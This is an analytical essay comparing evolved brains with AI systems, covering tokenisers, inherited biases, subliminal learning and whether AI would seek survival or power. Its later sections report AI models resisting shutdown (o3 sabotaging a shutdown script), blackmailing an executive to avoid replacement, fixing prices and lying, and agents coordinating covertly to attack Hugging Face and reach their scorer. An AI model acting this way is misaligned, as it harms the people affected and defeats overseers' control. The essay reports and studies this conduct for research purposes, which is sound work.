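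### Limits on brains

Brains have physical limits as well as historical ones. An adult's brain is about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, roughly 20 watts. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post about whether such limits also apply to AI, lists several others, including the need to get rid of heat. Neuron size is another. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons seem to help brains process complex information, but neurons in the cortex are already close to the size at which molecular channels opening by chance would set off false signals.

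Birth is another limit. A baby's head fits tightly through the pelvis of a mother who also has to walk upright, although its brain is less than a third of adult size. (The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and her colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's energy supply, more than her pelvis, decides when pregnancy ends.)

Nerve signals are also slow, and speeding them up takes space. In a nerve fibre without an insulating sheath, speed rises with roughly the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed requires four times the diameter and sixteen times the volume. Doubling the speed in an insulated fibre requires only about twice the diameter and four times the volume. At 10 metres a second, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain, while light in an optical fibre covers about 2,000 kilometres in the same time.

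The human brain has to fit through the mother's pelvis at birth and run on what one person can eat. Engineered minds arguably escape both limits. Nvidia's H100, a chip for training AI, draws up to 700 watts, about as much as 35 human brains, and companies run tens of thousands of such chips together. *There are no free lunches* adds that evolution did not select people mainly for solving large technical problems. Someone in a group may gain more by being likeable and sharing in what cleverer people work out than by growing a more capable brain, which would need more energy.

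This is a good reason to think that human intelligence is not a natural maximum. But we can't infer from it how much further an artificial mind could go, since removing one limit may only expose the next.

### Trade-offs for any intelligence

The blog post replies to the writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argue that some trade-offs apply to every mind. Kelly compares a general intelligence to a Swiss army knife, which does many things fairly well but none as well as a specialised tool. Hoel appeals to a "no free lunch" principle, according to which a mind that gets better at one kind of thinking gets worse at another. He cites savants, who have an extraordinary gift, such as for calculation, alongside serious difficulties in other areas.

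The principle takes its name from theorems that are correct but much narrower. Consider all eight strings of three binary digits. Any rule for guessing the third digit from the first two is right for exactly four of them, so all rules do equally well on average. But in the real world, some problems occur more often than others, and a learner that exploits these regularities can beat one that doesn't on nearly every problem that matters.

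*There are no free lunches* also replies that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that some savants function well generally. This evidence against trade-offs is weaker than it looks, because healthier brains could be better at everything while each brain still has to divide limited resources among its abilities. Similarly, rich people tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, even though money spent on a house can't also buy a car.

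Machines do face some trade-offs. A program can spend longer on a problem or answer sooner, and it can store results or recalculate them. Light takes a microsecond to cross a data centre 300 metres wide, and a processor running at two billion cycles a second completes 2,000 cycles in that time. But none of these trade-offs limits machines to human-level ability. Kelly may be right that specialised programs will beat a general one at each separate task, but the general program could still outperform people.

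### Tokens

AI systems also have leftovers from the past. One of the clearest is the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which the programmer Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress files. The method starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side and makes that pair a new unit. After tens of thousands of repetitions, a common word is a single token and a rare one is several.

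Splitting text into tokens rather than characters saves a lot of computation. English tokens average about four characters, so a text split into characters would be about four times as long. A transformer compares every position with earlier ones, so the computation for those comparisons would grow about sixteenfold.

A drawback of tokenization is that the model receives a code for each token and not its spelling. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested how well the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could count a given letter in lists of 11 to 13 words, many of them obscure. It was right 27.3 per cent of the time, which rose to 97.6 per cent after fine-tuning on 39,600 examples. Tokens make letter counting harder, but training can overcome this difficulty.

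Tokenisers are harder to replace than to work around, because the weights at a model's input and output belong to particular tokens and the layers between have adjusted to them. Researchers at Meta built the Byte Latent Transformer (2024), which works from the raw bytes of a text, and reported that it matched token-based models with up to 8 billion weights for the same training computation. Engineers can remove the tokeniser, but usually only by training a new model, whereas natural selection cannot redesign the giraffe from scratch.

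### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but processors then were poor at the huge numbers of simple, parallel calculations these networks need. Chips designed for video games turned out to be good at them. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in pictures. A year later, as Hooker recounts, another group did nearly the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

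Popular networks and chips come to fit each other more closely, because chip makers improve the operations those networks use, above all multiplying large tables of numbers, and researchers prefer ideas that run quickly on those chips. In 2019, Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described how capsule networks, which keep track of the position and orientation of an object's parts, ran badly on existing chips and software. A better idea that runs this badly might look worse than existing ones in every experiment researchers can afford.

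It is hard to say how much progress AI has lost because some ideas didn't suit the available chips, since nobody can rerun the history with different ones. The transformer's success wasn't purely luck, because its inventors chose a design that would let chips process a whole sentence at once. Hardware resembles an animal's environment as much as its ancestry, but it is path-dependent because the design of the next chip depends on which networks succeeded on the last one.

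### Old weights and old data

Developers also reuse trained models as parts of new ones. In reinforcement learning, they often score answers with a reward model, usually made from a pretrained language model, so that people don't have to score each one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in what reward models favour to the pretrained models they were made from. It adds that a common precaution, penalising the new model for drifting far from its starting point, deals with only half the problem. The new model can inherit one bias from its own pretraining and another from the reward model.

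Later models also learn from text that earlier ones wrote, as Dalla Riva pointed out. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), the makers of Qwen2.5 used chat models from the previous generation, Qwen2, to filter and balance the pretraining text and to write some of it.

### Where a model's biases come from

People make systematic errors in judgment, which psychologists call cognitive biases. In the framing effect, for example, people like a treatment more when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Language models have such biases too, and could have absorbed them from the mass of human text used in pretraining or from the much smaller set of examples used in fine-tuning.

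In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of examples, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination, which made twelve models. They then measured 32 biases by comparing pairs of prompts. To test anchoring, for instance, they asked how much of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether the answer would be more than 74 per cent. Scores ranged from −1, the strongest possible shift against the human direction, to 1, the strongest possible shift in that direction.

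Itzhak and colleagues found that models' bias scores grouped better by pretrained model than by fine-tuning data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from fine-tuning. The silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and far apart and near 0 when they overlap, was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

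These groupings are still weak. The average distance between models with different pretraining was only about 12 per cent greater than between models with the same pretraining. For fine-tuning data, the difference was about 4 per cent. The experiment shows that fine-tuning mostly left the cause of the biases in place, but it doesn't show that the pretraining text was that cause, because the two pretrained models also differed in architecture and size.

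Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one open model, Olmo-3-7B, through every stage of its training. They gave it 4,442 requests to make an arbitrary choice, asking each one 30 times directly and once in each of 30 everyday situations. After its first fine-tuning, the model always said monarch when asked directly for a random popular butterfly, and chose it in 93 per cent of the situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call this a deep bias. When asked for a random number, the model said 42 in 73 per cent of direct answers but in only 13 per cent of the situations, which makes 42 a shallow bias.

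The pretrained model had deep biases on 9.8 per cent of the requests, which rose to 12.6 per cent after all the later stages. Shallow biases rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent. Among the deepest biases after the first fine-tuning stage, 62.3 per cent had the same favourite answer as the pretrained model, compared with 20.7 per cent among the shallowest. Where biases appear to come from therefore depends partly on how one asks the model, and a test with a single wording will mostly pick up what fine-tuning added.

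Vo and colleagues also found that deep biases were harder to remove. Further fine-tuning for variety reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. This difference may not mean much, because deep biases were rarer to begin with. If the starting rates were those measured after the first fine-tuning stage (10.8 per cent for deep biases and 25.0 per cent for shallow ones), both kinds fell by about two fifths.

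Some biases seem to come from later training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning makes models biased on geopolitical questions, such as whose military action was justified. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations* reports that pretrained models almost never change an answer because of a cue in the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, but fine-tuned models often do.

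Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, suggest how to reconcile this with Itzhak's result. They traced four kinds of cue to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from one position in the text to another. In most of the models they tested, all four relied largely on the same heads, which already played this role in the pretrained models. Most pretrained models followed cues in plain text. About 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's answers, with no cues in them, were enough to activate the same heads in the chat format. Reinforcement learning then almost always strengthened the effect. A researcher who tested only the chat format would see a bias appear during fine-tuning, although most of the mechanism existed before it. This resembles Jacob's account of the lung, in which an existing part acquires a new job.

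### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass from one model to another through text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their basic experiment runs as follows:

1. Instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a second copy, the student, on those numbers.
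4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

After training on numbers from a teacher model instructed to prefer owls, a student model named owls more often than it had before, and more often than a student whose teacher had no such instruction. The preference did not pass between models with different origins, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Simple mathematics shows why shared origins matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, and let J be the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. If training penalises the square of this difference, one step of gradient descent moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

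Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst sideways. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this type. The student's responses about numbers and owls change together because they depend on the same weights, just as selection for long legs also made the wolves heavier in the example of Lande's equation. The argument fails if the student and teacher start with different weights, because the student then has a different J.

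The proof doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its instructions, because the two have the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such an instruction acts like a fixed quantity added to the network's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar one.

Later groups have confirmed the effect but found that it varies with the model and the teacher's preference. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 and almost none in Ministral. In Qwen, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump named him in 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent with ordinary numbers. But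 students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the comparison students did.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious doubt in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. Its rank sets how many independent directions the correction can use. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed best at middling ranks, and not at all when they trained every weight. The effect also usually required the same system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, in training and testing. An untrained Qwen model chose the wolf 8.9 per cent of the time. A student chose it 50.4 per cent of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9 per cent with an empty one.

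That makes accidental transfer less likely in models whose developers retrain all the weights, though many developers use LoRA. The reported limits also have exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

Abilities can pass this way too, not only a taste for animals. Dubiński and colleagues had a teacher model that was good at counting letters answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything to do with letters or spelling. Students trained on the answers improved at letter counting from 27.3 per cent to as much as 59.8 per cent, while a student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6 per cent. These experiments also used LoRA, so Nief's objection still applies.

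Student models may pick up a teacher model's topic more than its attitude to that topic. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and others on numbers from teachers that hated them. The first group named the cat as an animal they loved in 42 per cent of answers and the second in 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. However, students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named them as favourites. Amjith and colleagues could also detect the topic in the students' weights. They compared the changes in each student's weights with the directions that represent 12,688 English words, and the right word ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them.

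### Errors left by next-word prediction

The training task also leaves habits in a model. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tries to predict a language model's mistakes from the task that pretraining shaped it to do, guessing the next word. A model trained this way should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with correctness.

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so the rule for decoding a message is the same however probable the message is. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave such ciphers to o1, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It decoded 92 per cent of messages correctly when the hidden text was highly probable, but only 47 per cent when it was improbable.

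Suppose the evidence from a model's decoding favours the right but unusual word by 9 to 1, while ordinary text favours a common word in its place by 50 to 1. A good text predictor multiplies the two and favours the wrong word by 50 to 9. If careful reasoning raises the evidence from decoding to 999 to 1, the predictor picks the right word about 95 per cent of the time, so reasoning would reduce the bias but not remove it.

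McCoy and colleagues found roughly that. o1 did much better than earlier models on unusual versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost perfectly, but used more tokens than it did for ordinary acronyms. When they made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. They tested a version from September 2024, several generations behind current models, so the 47 per cent is best read as evidence of what the training task can leave behind, not as a limit on models today.

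Some critics have long argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has an independent one in a thousand chance of ruining the answer, only about 37 per cent of thousand-token answers would avoid such an error. This calculation assumes that the model can't notice and repair its mistakes, but reasoning models often do.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that the training itself can hinder learning to plan. In its main example, several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is difficult. During training the model sees the correct earlier steps, so it can get all the later ones right by following the links, and may never learn to choose the first. This failure isn't universal. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, often picked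 the rhyme before it began the second line.

### Shortcuts and leftovers

Many psychologists think that human biases are often efficient solutions for a mind with little time and information, so it would be wrong to count every bias as a defect. Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer asked students in Chicago and Munich whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, which was a good reason to choose it because bigger cities tend to be better known.

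Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues explain anchoring in a similar way. Suppose someone's first guess is 40 units from the right answer, and each step of thought takes effort but halves the error. The first five steps remove 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 units. If a step is worth the effort only when it removes more than 4 units, the person should stop after three steps, which leaves the answer 5 units too close to the first guess. If a step is worth the effort whenever it removes more than 1 unit, they should take five steps, which leaves an error of 1.25 units. On this account, anchoring results from stopping at a sensible point, and it should shrink when thinking takes less effort.

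That prediction offers a way to tell whether a model's bias is a shortcut that saves effort or an inherited habit, since developers can let it reason for longer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave 30 short decision problems to seven models from four companies and recorded how many tokens of reasoning each one used. Anchors shifted the models' answers in the same direction as they shift people's, by an average of 16 per cent of the scale. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned much more when given a larger allowance, and its biases overall were no smaller with several hundred tokens of reasoning than with none. The other models' biases did not reliably decline either. Telling the models to repeat the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five anchoring problems, though with so few problems this could be chance.

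This counts against the idea that models anchor to save time. Simple copying of human habits doesn't explain all the results either, because the framing effect was reversed in all seven models. Kraishan suggests that later training may have overcorrected for this effect. The experiment used five problems for each bias and fairly short reasoning, so it can't settle either question.

A model might also use shortcuts to save room in its weights. That room is limited, and a crude rule takes up less of it than an accurate one. A shortcut wouldn't save time within a single pass through a typical network, because a pass takes about as much computation for an easy question as for a hard one. If a bias exists because it saves room, it should weaken in larger models trained on the same text. A bias inherited from the text could stay just as strong, or even get stronger, because a larger model imitates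 the text more closely.

Researchers can also remove the suspected shortcut and see what gets worse, for example by switching off the attention heads that Gupta and colleagues identified. In ordinary documents, "I think the answer is B" is probably followed by B more often than by C, so a network that follows the cue predicts text better. If switching off the heads made the model worse at predicting documents but better at answering questions, following the cue would be useful in pretraining but a harmful leftover in an assistant. The same may be true of the preference for probable text, which helps a model read a misspelt sentence but makes it worse at decoding a cipher.

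The most direct test of inheritance would be to pretrain one architecture on different bodies of text and see whether the biases change with the text. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but decided it would cost too much.

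## Whether an AI without an evolutionary past would seek survival or power

Evolution gave people desires as well as habits of judgment. People fear death, and many like to be in charge. Whether an artificial mind would share those desires depends on what causes them.

Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that an AI without an evolutionary past would not seek survival or power. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and it does not produce a wish to rule any more than horns do. People confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history, when cleverness helped our ancestors gain rank and rank helped them have offspring. Natural selection supplied the goals as instincts, which even the simplest organisms have. AI systems never went through natural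 selection and never needed a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Steven Pinker made much the same argument in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), writing that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. *We're told to fear robots*, a later version in Popular Science, compares the worry to fearing that jet planes, which now fly better than eagles, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle.

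Zador and LeCun's evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and only the males sometimes fight. This is good evidence that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance, but it doesn't show that an animal can be intelligent without seeking survival, because elephants and orangutans of both sexes try not to get killed. All animals have been through natural selection, so comparing species can't show whether intelligence alone would produce self-preservation.

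The argument also rules out only one cause of self-preservation, so an AI without an evolutionary past might still protect itself for some other reason.

### Two senses of "goal"

Boudry defends a similar position by separating two meanings of the word "goal". Evolved creatures have drives that stay the same across situations and come with a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model does nothing unless someone prompts it.

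Boudry treats deception in the same way. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't intend anything, but its genes spread when the markings fool a predator. He argues that when a deployed model writes something false, it only appears to deceive, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the falsehood. (Competition among models could weaken that claim if the more persuasive ones got more successors.) He accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

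The distinction is real, and people who write about AI often blur it. But it settles less than Boudry suggests, since a narrow target can still take a long time and many steps to reach. One of his readers replied that AI agents already pursue goals over short periods and that these periods are getting longer. A system with a narrow target might protect itself in order to reach that target, even without a drive to survive.

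### Fetching the coffee

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines and acquire resources unless its designers took special care. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as means to almost any end.

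For self-preservation, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system has a goal about how the world turns out, such as coffee arriving on a desk.
2. It predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the one that serves the goal best.
3. If someone switches it off, the goal becomes less likely to come about.
4. The system can prevent this, at a cost smaller than the benefit.
5. It therefore prevents it, unless something else in its goal counts against doing so.

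The argument for seeking power has the same form, with money, computing power or access to other machines in place of staying on.

When LeCun shared his article with Zador on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the coffee example. Suppose a robot values coffee at 1 and no coffee at 0, and there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.98, and disabling it first has an expected value of 1, so a robot that only maximises expected value will disable the switch even if it has no fear of death. But if disabling the switch delayed the coffee, and late coffee was worth only 0.95, the robot would leave the switch alone.

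LeCun answered that the robot would lose its reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee, and that nobody sensible would build such a machine without safeguards in its objective. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 and the designers subtract 0.1 for tampering with the switch. Tampering is then worth 0.9, so the robot leaves the switch alone when it expects no shutdown. But if it sees someone walking towards the switch and puts the chance of a shutdown at 50 per cent, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.5, and it tampers. LeCun's safeguard can work, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter tampering even when someone is likely to use the switch.

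Some researchers have tried to show that most goals favour an AI staying on. Suppose a system can end up either off or in one of three other states that it can reach only while running. If its goal ranks these four states at random, one of the other three will rank first in 75 per cent of cases. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). However, developers don't pick goals at random, and training that rewards a model for stopping when told to could make "off" rank first in far more than 25 per cent of cases.

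The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow got a weaker result even for random goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he found that agents with such goals are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep more options open later. He found no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and gathering resources.

The first two steps are also doubtful for a chatbot, which can give a good answer without any preference about what happens afterwards. They are more plausible when reinforcement learning rewards an agent for finishing a long task, because an interrupted attempt usually gets no reward. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied to lower its costs, which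 served the goal but which nobody had asked it to do. The simulation shows that a model can find unwelcome ways to reach a goal, though it didn't test whether the model would protect itself.

Critics such as the commenters in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* say Pinker has argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. He is right that being smart is not the same as wanting something, but the coffee robot already has a goal. It protects itself because it predicts that being switched off would keep it from delivering the coffee. Unlike an animal that fears death, it would stop protecting itself once the coffee was on the desk.

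### Drives learned from text

A language model could also pick up something like a survival drive by imitation, since it learns from text written by people who have one. That text includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on different text. The first got ordinary web text. The second got web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The third got ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents showing AI systems misbehaving, and the fourth got a similar mix in which the synthetic documents showed them behaving well.

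They then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One of the actions is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. In one example, a model designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Like avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, the misaligned actions would help a model pursue many different goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but not those in the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, as a percentage.

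| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Random guessing would give a score of 50 per cent, so some of the first model's misaligned choices may come from an inability to tell the options apart. The text about misbehaving AI only moved the score to that level. The drop after filtering is better evidence that ordinary web text makes misaligned choices more likely. But the filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, so the drop may not be due only to removing discussion of AI. The good examples had the largest effect, which carried over to situations that the documents didn't cover.

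Tice and colleagues also gave all four models the same fine-tuning. With standing instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one pretrained on ordinary text. But the model pretrained on extra text about AI misbehaviour also chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for fine-tuning to target. Other ways of adding such text did leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices, so the effect of bad examples on a finished assistant depends on how they are added to training.

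To explain such results, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters. They say that fine-tuning selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and that each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code when users haven't asked for it can start expressing a wish to harm people. The training doesn't have this broad effect if the users' prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it then no longer suggests a malicious character.

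Marks and colleagues describe a case in which someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that makes paperclips at humanity's expense is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and they find it extremely implausible that fine-tuning had rewarded this goal. They add that few AI characters in fiction are comfortable with being turned off, and recommend writing some who are and adding them to the training text.

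If this account is right, Zador and LeCun's argument has a gap, because a model can behave as if it had a survival drive even though natural selection never acted on it and no engineer decided to put one in. The behaviour also seems easier to change than an animal's instinct, since documents making up 1 per cent of the training text cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour comes from the Assistant character. AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning without any human characters, so more reinforcement learning could give a model goals that don't belong to the Assistant.

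One of their experiments suggests that preferences can already show up in text the model doesn't write as the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message, in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it avoids, and had it continue the message. In one case, it predicted the side that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other side 1 per cent. Its pretrained version typically gave the two sides about equal chances.

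### Where kindness came from

Evolution also produced friendship, love and honesty, so a mind without an evolutionary past might lack these as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The supplement's *Human Values Are Contingent* describes friendship as a distant echo of the need for allies in a tribe, and human kindness as the result of shortcuts evolution took at one stage.

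If Anyone Builds It's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that our ancestors did better when others saw them as good friends. The genome is too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that made people real friends were a shortcut to the same result. Honesty may have a similar origin. People had to look honest long before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe, and some ended up caring about honesty for its own sake.

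Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly, so it can fit a huge number of separate patterns of conversation. A network trained this way could learn what a loyal friend would say in each situation without being loyal, much as a person can predict what a drunk will say without getting drunk. According to the supplement, training inside a simulated tribe would not fix this, because nobody knows all the causes of human kindness and a different search method would probably find different solutions. Even evolution usually found solutions other than kindness, and lions, for instance, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

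This is a fair objection to the view that an AI's lack of an evolutionary past is simply reassuring. Zador and LeCun expect such an AI to have no instinct to dominate, but their reasoning also implies that it wouldn't instinctively spare anyone who got in the way of its task.

The claim about small genomes is harder to assess. The supplement says that biologists are still exploring guesses about how these traits evolved, and its own account is one of them. Animals that kill rivals' young also have small genomes, so a small genome alone can't produce kindness.

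The comparison with the drunk applies to vices as well as virtues, so if a model can predict kind people without becoming kind, it can also predict power-hungry people without becoming power-hungry. Someone who expects models to absorb the vices in human text but not the virtues needs a reason for the difference. Instrumental convergence could be that reason, because staying on helps with most goals and kindness doesn't. Tice and colleagues' results count against that expectation, since good examples changed their models' choices far more than bad ones did. But their models only had to choose between two described actions, and a model could pass such a test by merely predicting what a well-behaved AI would do.

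### Tests of self-preservation

Researchers ran several direct tests in 2025. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged the script to keep working. It did this in 7 of 100 runs even when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown, and far more often without that instruction.

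Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When they told the models plainly that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. This is strong evidence against a fixed survival drive in those models, since clearer instructions would not lead an animal to accept its own death. The result fits an agent that has learned to finish tasks and removes obstacles unless clearly told not to.

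Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a more dramatic test. A model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models from several companies threatened to expose the affair, including Claude Opus 4 in 96 per cent of runs. Some did so even when the replacement would have had the same goals. Instrumental convergence does not easily explain this, because a successor with the same goals would have carried on the work. Imitation explains it better, since a character in a thriller would want to save itself.

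The test is easy to criticise because the story contained a threat, a secret and very little else, and a model trained on fiction could tell what was supposed to happen next. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises research on scheming AI more broadly. It compares this research to the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and read too much into what the animals did. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test, though what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its choice.

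On Marks and colleagues' account, the Assistant is always a character, so the behaviour can do harm even if it is role-play. A character with access to a real email account can send a real threat. Role-play matters more for judging how common the behaviour is, because a contrived story shows what a model can do in such a story but not how often it would do it at work. By 2026, Tice and colleagues had also shown that a model's choices in such situations depend heavily on its pretraining text and standing instructions, which again makes a fixed drive unlikely.

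Researchers could tell the explanations apart by threatening shutdown at different times. An agent that resists shutdown only to finish its task should resist before the task is finished and not afterwards, while an agent that imitates people's fear of death might resist at either time.

### The Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had written a story for the agents to act out, so one of the main objections to the staged tests doesn't apply.

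OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and sorted their apparent reasons. An agent could have several:

- 97 wanted access to the program that would score them, or information about it.
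- 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally.
- 44 were exploring in case something useful turned up.
- 25 wanted to reset the program they were supposed to attack.
- 25 were following another agent's assignment.
- 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group.

For about 60 of them, the main reason was to understand the scorer or get its code. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a solution obtained in the wrong way, although OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

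One of Boudry's readers cited the attack as a case of "functional self-preservation", but the agents' reasoning gives little support for that. None of the categories concerns staying in operation, and some agents knowingly risked their own runs to get information for the others. One agreed to end its run early with a very large budget left, reasoning that its chances might already be close to zero. Another wrote that its "gut" was against throwing its budget away, but seems to have decided to go ahead because the result would help many others.

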